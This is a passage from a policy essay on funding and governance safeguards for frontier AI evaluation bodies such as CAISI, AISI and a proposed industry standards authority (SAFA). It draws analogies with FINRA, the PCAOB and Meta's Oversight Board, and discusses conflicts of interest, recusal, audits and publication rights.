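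FINRA gets its money from the brokers it regulates, but it has protections that the brokers cannot easily remove. Most firms that trade for the public must belong to it. The SEC supervises it and can suspend changes to its fees. Its board must have more members from outside the industry than from within it. FINRA also has thousands of member firms, so few of them could damage its budget by leaving, even if the law let them.

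Nguyen and colleagues note that these protections have not ended worries about FINRA's independence. Board members meant to represent the public can acquire new interests over time, which may shift the board's priorities. FINRA also keeps the fines it imposes, which may give it a reason to be severe.

Hassabis originally planned for federal supervision. Three days after he published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal. The effort then stalled. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new rules, and that the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it went further.

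The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working together. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027. The body's working title was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). There was no confirmed report of a launch by early December 2026.

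SAFA would write standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, noted that SAFA's enforcement powers were still undefined. The founders had also not decided whether SAFA would run its own tests or how it would divide the work with CAISI, which some founders thought had too few resources.

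Without a supervisor like the SEC, SAFA would lack the FINRA model's most important protection. If the three founders shared its costs equally, each would provide a third of its income and could threaten to leave. They could also write standards that suited their own products. 李 reported concerns that the body could keep competitors out, especially developers of open models, who might have little say in the rules.

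Even well-qualified leaders could have conflicts of interest. Candidates for scientific adviser reportedly included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI, though the founders had not yet approached everyone on their list. If they joined, SAFA would need to keep Barnes out of any decision to certify METR and Christiano out of decisions on standards that affected OpenAI.

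Nguyen and colleagues would divide the work according to how easily money could distort it. They want no industry money to fund the specifications that define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Companies could pay for shared testing tools, which an engineering group such as MLCommons would maintain. Public-interest organisations would do the evaluations. For example, they suggest pairing RAND, for its experience of classified research, with the Center for Democracy & Technology, for its knowledge of civil rights.

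Their reason for treating specifications differently is convincing. A biased standard affects every report that relies on it, including those by honest testers, while a biased test affects only one report. If the standard sets the danger threshold too high, even an independent evaluator will pass models that deserve a warning.

Testing tools seem less safe to leave to industry. AISI found that limits on computing can hide a model's capabilities. If the companies' shared tools came with low limits, the results would look better even if the standard stayed the same. Neutral experts would have to check the tools and their default settings as well as the specifications.

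Neutral funding may also be hard to find. Government money comes with political pressure, and donors have their own views about which risks matter. Combining money from governments and foundations would at least prevent any one funder from deciding alone. Nguyen and colleagues also want to reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups, because officials in London or Tokyo may not trust an American body funded by American companies.

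### Should one body license, test and collect fees?

The Great American AI Act draft would let CAISI evaluate models, license IVOs and charge fees to both IVOs and large developers. SAFA could be in the same position if it certified auditors, tested models and depended on its members for funding.

Any two of these jobs create a conflict of interest when one body does both, such as licensing assessors and competing with them for customers. When one body does all three, outsiders who suspect that one job is affecting another also have nobody independent to ask.

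Kalkar and colleagues would forbid the body that approves IVOs from doing evaluations. The British government took the same view when it refused to let its new construction regulator test products. Yet Kalkar and colleagues would house the fund administrator inside the approving body, with separate governance, because they regard handling money as less of a conflict than testing. The PCAOB's example partly supports this view. It registers audit firms and gets most of its money from a levy on companies, but the companies cannot withhold the levy and the board does not audit their accounts.

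One practical argument for combining at least licensing and testing is that AI testers are scarce. CAISI had about a dozen staff in 2024, so splitting them among three bodies would have given each about four. People who never test models may also be unable to recognise a bad test. The British department responsible for building rules had no fire scientists, so it missed what BRE had left out of its report.

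A licensing body can keep its testers in practice without selling anything. It could repeat a random sample of its licensees' tests at its own expense, as the engineering colleges did with pollution readings in Gujarat. Alternatively, CAISI could keep testing and leave licensing to another part of government. The FRONTIER Act gives licensing to the Commerce Department and the job of developing evaluation standards to CAISI. This separates the two roles only partly, because CAISI belongs to that department and the Commerce Secretary would be responsible for both.

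### Safeguards inside the evaluation body

Even a good funding design needs rules for the people who do the evaluations, and some of these rules would help AISI and CAISI even if they charged no fees.

A multi-year funding settlement protects an evaluator from being punished in the next year's budget. If a government fixes the evaluator's budget for four years, a harsh report in the first year cannot affect its income until the fifth. In the fourth year, however, the evaluator is as exposed as it would be under yearly budgets. The government could reduce this problem by agreeing each new settlement two years before the old one runs out.

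Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, shows how far a private funder can be kept from influencing the body it pays for. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund the board for six years, or about $22 million a year. Kalkar and colleagues explain that the trust, not Meta, employs the board's members, and that its trustees must agree before a member's contract can end early. But the board has no other source of money and relies on Meta to top up the trust, which Meta can decline to do.

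Nguyen and colleagues suggest that each developer promise several years of funding and access in the same agreement, so that it could not quietly withdraw either. The access should include models used only inside the company. Such an agreement would make a withdrawal easier to see, but it would still need a penalty, and it would give little protection against a government order like the one that made Anthropic suspend access to Mythos 5.

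A cap on each developer's share of income would limit the harm if one of them left. Let F be the total that developers pay, s the largest developer's share of that total, and c the highest share of the body's whole income that any one company may provide. The body then needs other income, A, of at least:

A = F × (s ÷ c − 1)

If five developers each pay £6 million, total fees (F) are £30 million and the largest payer's share (s) is 20%. To keep each developer below a cap of 10% of its budget, the body needs another £30 million from elsewhere. If one developer pays half of the £30 million in fees, the body needs £120 million from elsewhere. With so few developers, a strict cap mostly determines how much public money the body needs. Tech Policy Press names heavy reliance on a single company as a risk, but its plan addresses this through rotation and a common fund.

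Recusal means that a person with a conflict takes no part in a decision. Kalkar and colleagues support a rule barring evaluators from assessing any company in which they or their close relatives own shares. A ban on hiring such people would be too strict, because former employees of AI companies often have to wait years before they can sell their shares. The rule should also cover competitors, because a tester with shares in one developer could gain from a damaging report on its rival. A few recusals might leave an evaluator as small as CAISI with nobody able to do the test, so it would need an arrangement to borrow people from elsewhere.

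Outside auditors have to examine the tests as well as the accounts. Kalkar and colleagues want reviewers to check a random sample of an IVO's evaluations, the most consequential ones, and any that have drawn credible complaints. If the reviewers find an unsupported conclusion, the IVO would repeat the work at its own expense. If reviewers picked one in five of AISI's evaluations at random, and AISI had softened three reports, the chance of their examining at least one of the three would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. That is probably enough to worry a manager, provided the reviewers can recognise a softened report.

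The evaluation body's right to publish must be enforceable against both ministers and developers. The developer should have a fixed period to correct factual errors and object to the release of trade secrets, after which the body publishes the report. Nguyen and colleagues recommend three levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous abilities. They want these levels to be agreed before the first classified finding, because officials tend to stretch the definition of national security when it isn't written down.

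Kalkar and colleagues add that every evaluation should produce a public statement of its scope, overall result and limits. An evaluator should also be free to report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a developer cannot get a good result by withholding information. AISI or CAISI could also publish the number of reports it was holding back, so that Parliament or Congress would know there was something to ask about. The number would be of no use to an attacker.
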